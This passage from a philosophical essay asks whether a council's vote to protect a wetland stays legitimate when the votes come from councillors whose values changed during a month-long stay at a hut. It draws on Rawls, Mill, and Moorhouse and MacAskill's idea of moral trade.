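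These figures don't show whether most people would agree if everyone went, as the campaigners might claim. One in three of the volunteers who opposed protection changed their minds. If the 560 opponents who stayed at home are like them, about 187 would change, and support would reach 59 per cent. If they stayed at home because marshes don't interest them and a visit wouldn't change that, support would remain at 40 per cent. The council could learn a little more by offering paid leave to people who can't afford a month off. It could also choose by lot which volunteers go first and compare them with those still waiting, but that would measure the effect only on people who want to go.

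Leaving out people who quit early also skews the result. If a visitor gets bored and leaves the hut after three days, and the organisers count only those who finish the month, they exclude her even though counting her would have divided the odds by 4.

Refusing needn't be a sign of ignorance, either. A farmer who has worked beside the wetland for forty years may decline the month because he has little to learn from it. Mill's test of competent judges would give his opinion a good deal of weight, but a survey of visitors to the hut would leave him out.

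### Binding those who declined

Suppose most of the council goes to the hut, comes to love the wetland and votes to protect it. A councillor who stayed home complains that he has to live under a law based on an experience he never had.

John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993) offers one answer to him. Rawls thought that people living under free institutions will always disagree about religion and the good life, and that only oppression could keep them all loyal to one doctrine. He hoped instead for an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles of justice for different reasons. A Christian might support freedom of religion because God wants willing believers, and an atheist because she wants to be left alone. Their deeper values haven't converged, but each thinks the principle is right, so their agreement is more than a truce that either would break once strong enough.

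Rawls held that citizens should be able to justify a society's most basic rules by reasons that others could reasonably be expected to accept. "You would agree if you had been there" doesn't meet this standard, because someone who stayed at home can't assess it. But Rawls applied the standard to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, and he gave wilderness preservation as an example of something that usually falls outside them. On his view, the council may protect the wetland by an ordinary majority vote, and members who have come to love it may vote accordingly. But the council may not force people to go to the hut, or take the vote away from those who refuse.

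This seems right to me, provided the councillors reached their new values fairly. If campaigners had drugged them, the vote would have no more authority than a verdict from a bribed judge. The majority also owes the family who needed the land compensation that is worth having by the family's own standards, since it can't expect the cranes to console them.

People who haven't had an experience can also impose their values on those who have. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that majorities may ban things they don't care about but a minority values highly. Their example is psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries prohibit. Someone who regards a psilocybin session as one of the best days of her life might say that the law she lives under is based on other people's inexperience.

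### Settling the matter without agreement

The council may not need anyone's values to change. In moral trade, people with different values each give way on something they care less about. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so Bob starts recycling, Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved.

Suppose a proposal needs the votes of both Anna and Ben. Protecting the wetland is worth 10 to Anna and −3 to Ben, and a bus to the outlying farms is worth 8 to Ben and −2 to Anna. Each proposal would fail alone. The two proposals together are worth 8 to Anna and 5 to Ben, so both vote for the pair without needing a new experience to change their values.

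Partial convergence can even make such bargains harder. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that two people who both care about worship, but of different gods, may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist. Ben might come home from the hut caring about the wetland above all else, but wanting boardwalks so that everyone could enjoy it, while Anna wants to keep people out. He would then no longer give way in exchange for a bus. New values can also expose a person to threats. A landowner who knows that Ben now loves the wetland can threaten to drain the part he owns unless Ben pays him.

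The terms of a trade depend on what each side could do without a deal, so people with little power may get little from it. And if Ben was making a mistake, trade wouldn't correct it, but an experience might. That is one reason to keep the hut open even if the council can settle the vote without it.

### Dissenters and the way back

Even if the converted are right, people who haven't had the experience are useful to them as a comparison group. If everyone in the district goes to the hut, it will have influenced everyone's opinion, and a mistake it causes will look like common sense. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even people with true opinions need opponents, because without opposition they forget the reasons for what they believe.

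Dissenters can correct a mistake only if the council can still change course. The council can repeal a protection order in an afternoon, but a drained wetland may take decades to recover, if it ever does. That is a reason to protect the wetland first and keep deliberating, though a weaker one than it seems, because a family that has sold its farm won't get it back when the order lapses. The council could lease the land instead of buying it, and hold a new vote in ten years that includes people who have never been to the hut.

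It would be best to agree on these rules before anyone goes. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that people may accept a fair process more readily before they know where reflection will take them. Before the first trip, neither Anna nor Ben knows whose side the hut will help, so both have reason to want a month on the farm as well, an order of visits chosen by lot, and a date for reviewing the decision. Afterwards, whoever has gained votes will be tempted to think these precautions unnecessary.

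### The comparison with education

A defender of the hut can reply that schools already do all this. They shape children's values for a decade or longer without the children's consent, and those children grow up to pass laws that bind everyone. If a law lost its authority whenever voters' values were shaped by experiences that others didn't share, hardly any law would have authority.

The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks a vote is suspect merely because an experience shaped it. If the councillor who stayed at home learned at school that land is there to be used, the council has no reason to treat his vote as the neutral one.

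It doesn't show that the state may send adults to the hut, because Ben, unlike a young child, already has values of his own. Rawls also wanted to limit what the state could require of schools. He thought they should teach children their rights, including that they are free to leave their religion, and prepare them to support themselves and cooperate with others. He accepted that this would influence the children's values, and regretted some of the effects, but he didn't want the state to aim at making them all liberals in their private lives.

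Mill feared that state schooling would make people exactly alike. He wanted the law to require every child to be educated, but thought any state-run schools should be one experiment among many. The council could treat the hut the same way. It could pay for anyone who wants to go, pay equally for a month on a farm, and let a school take its pupils to both.
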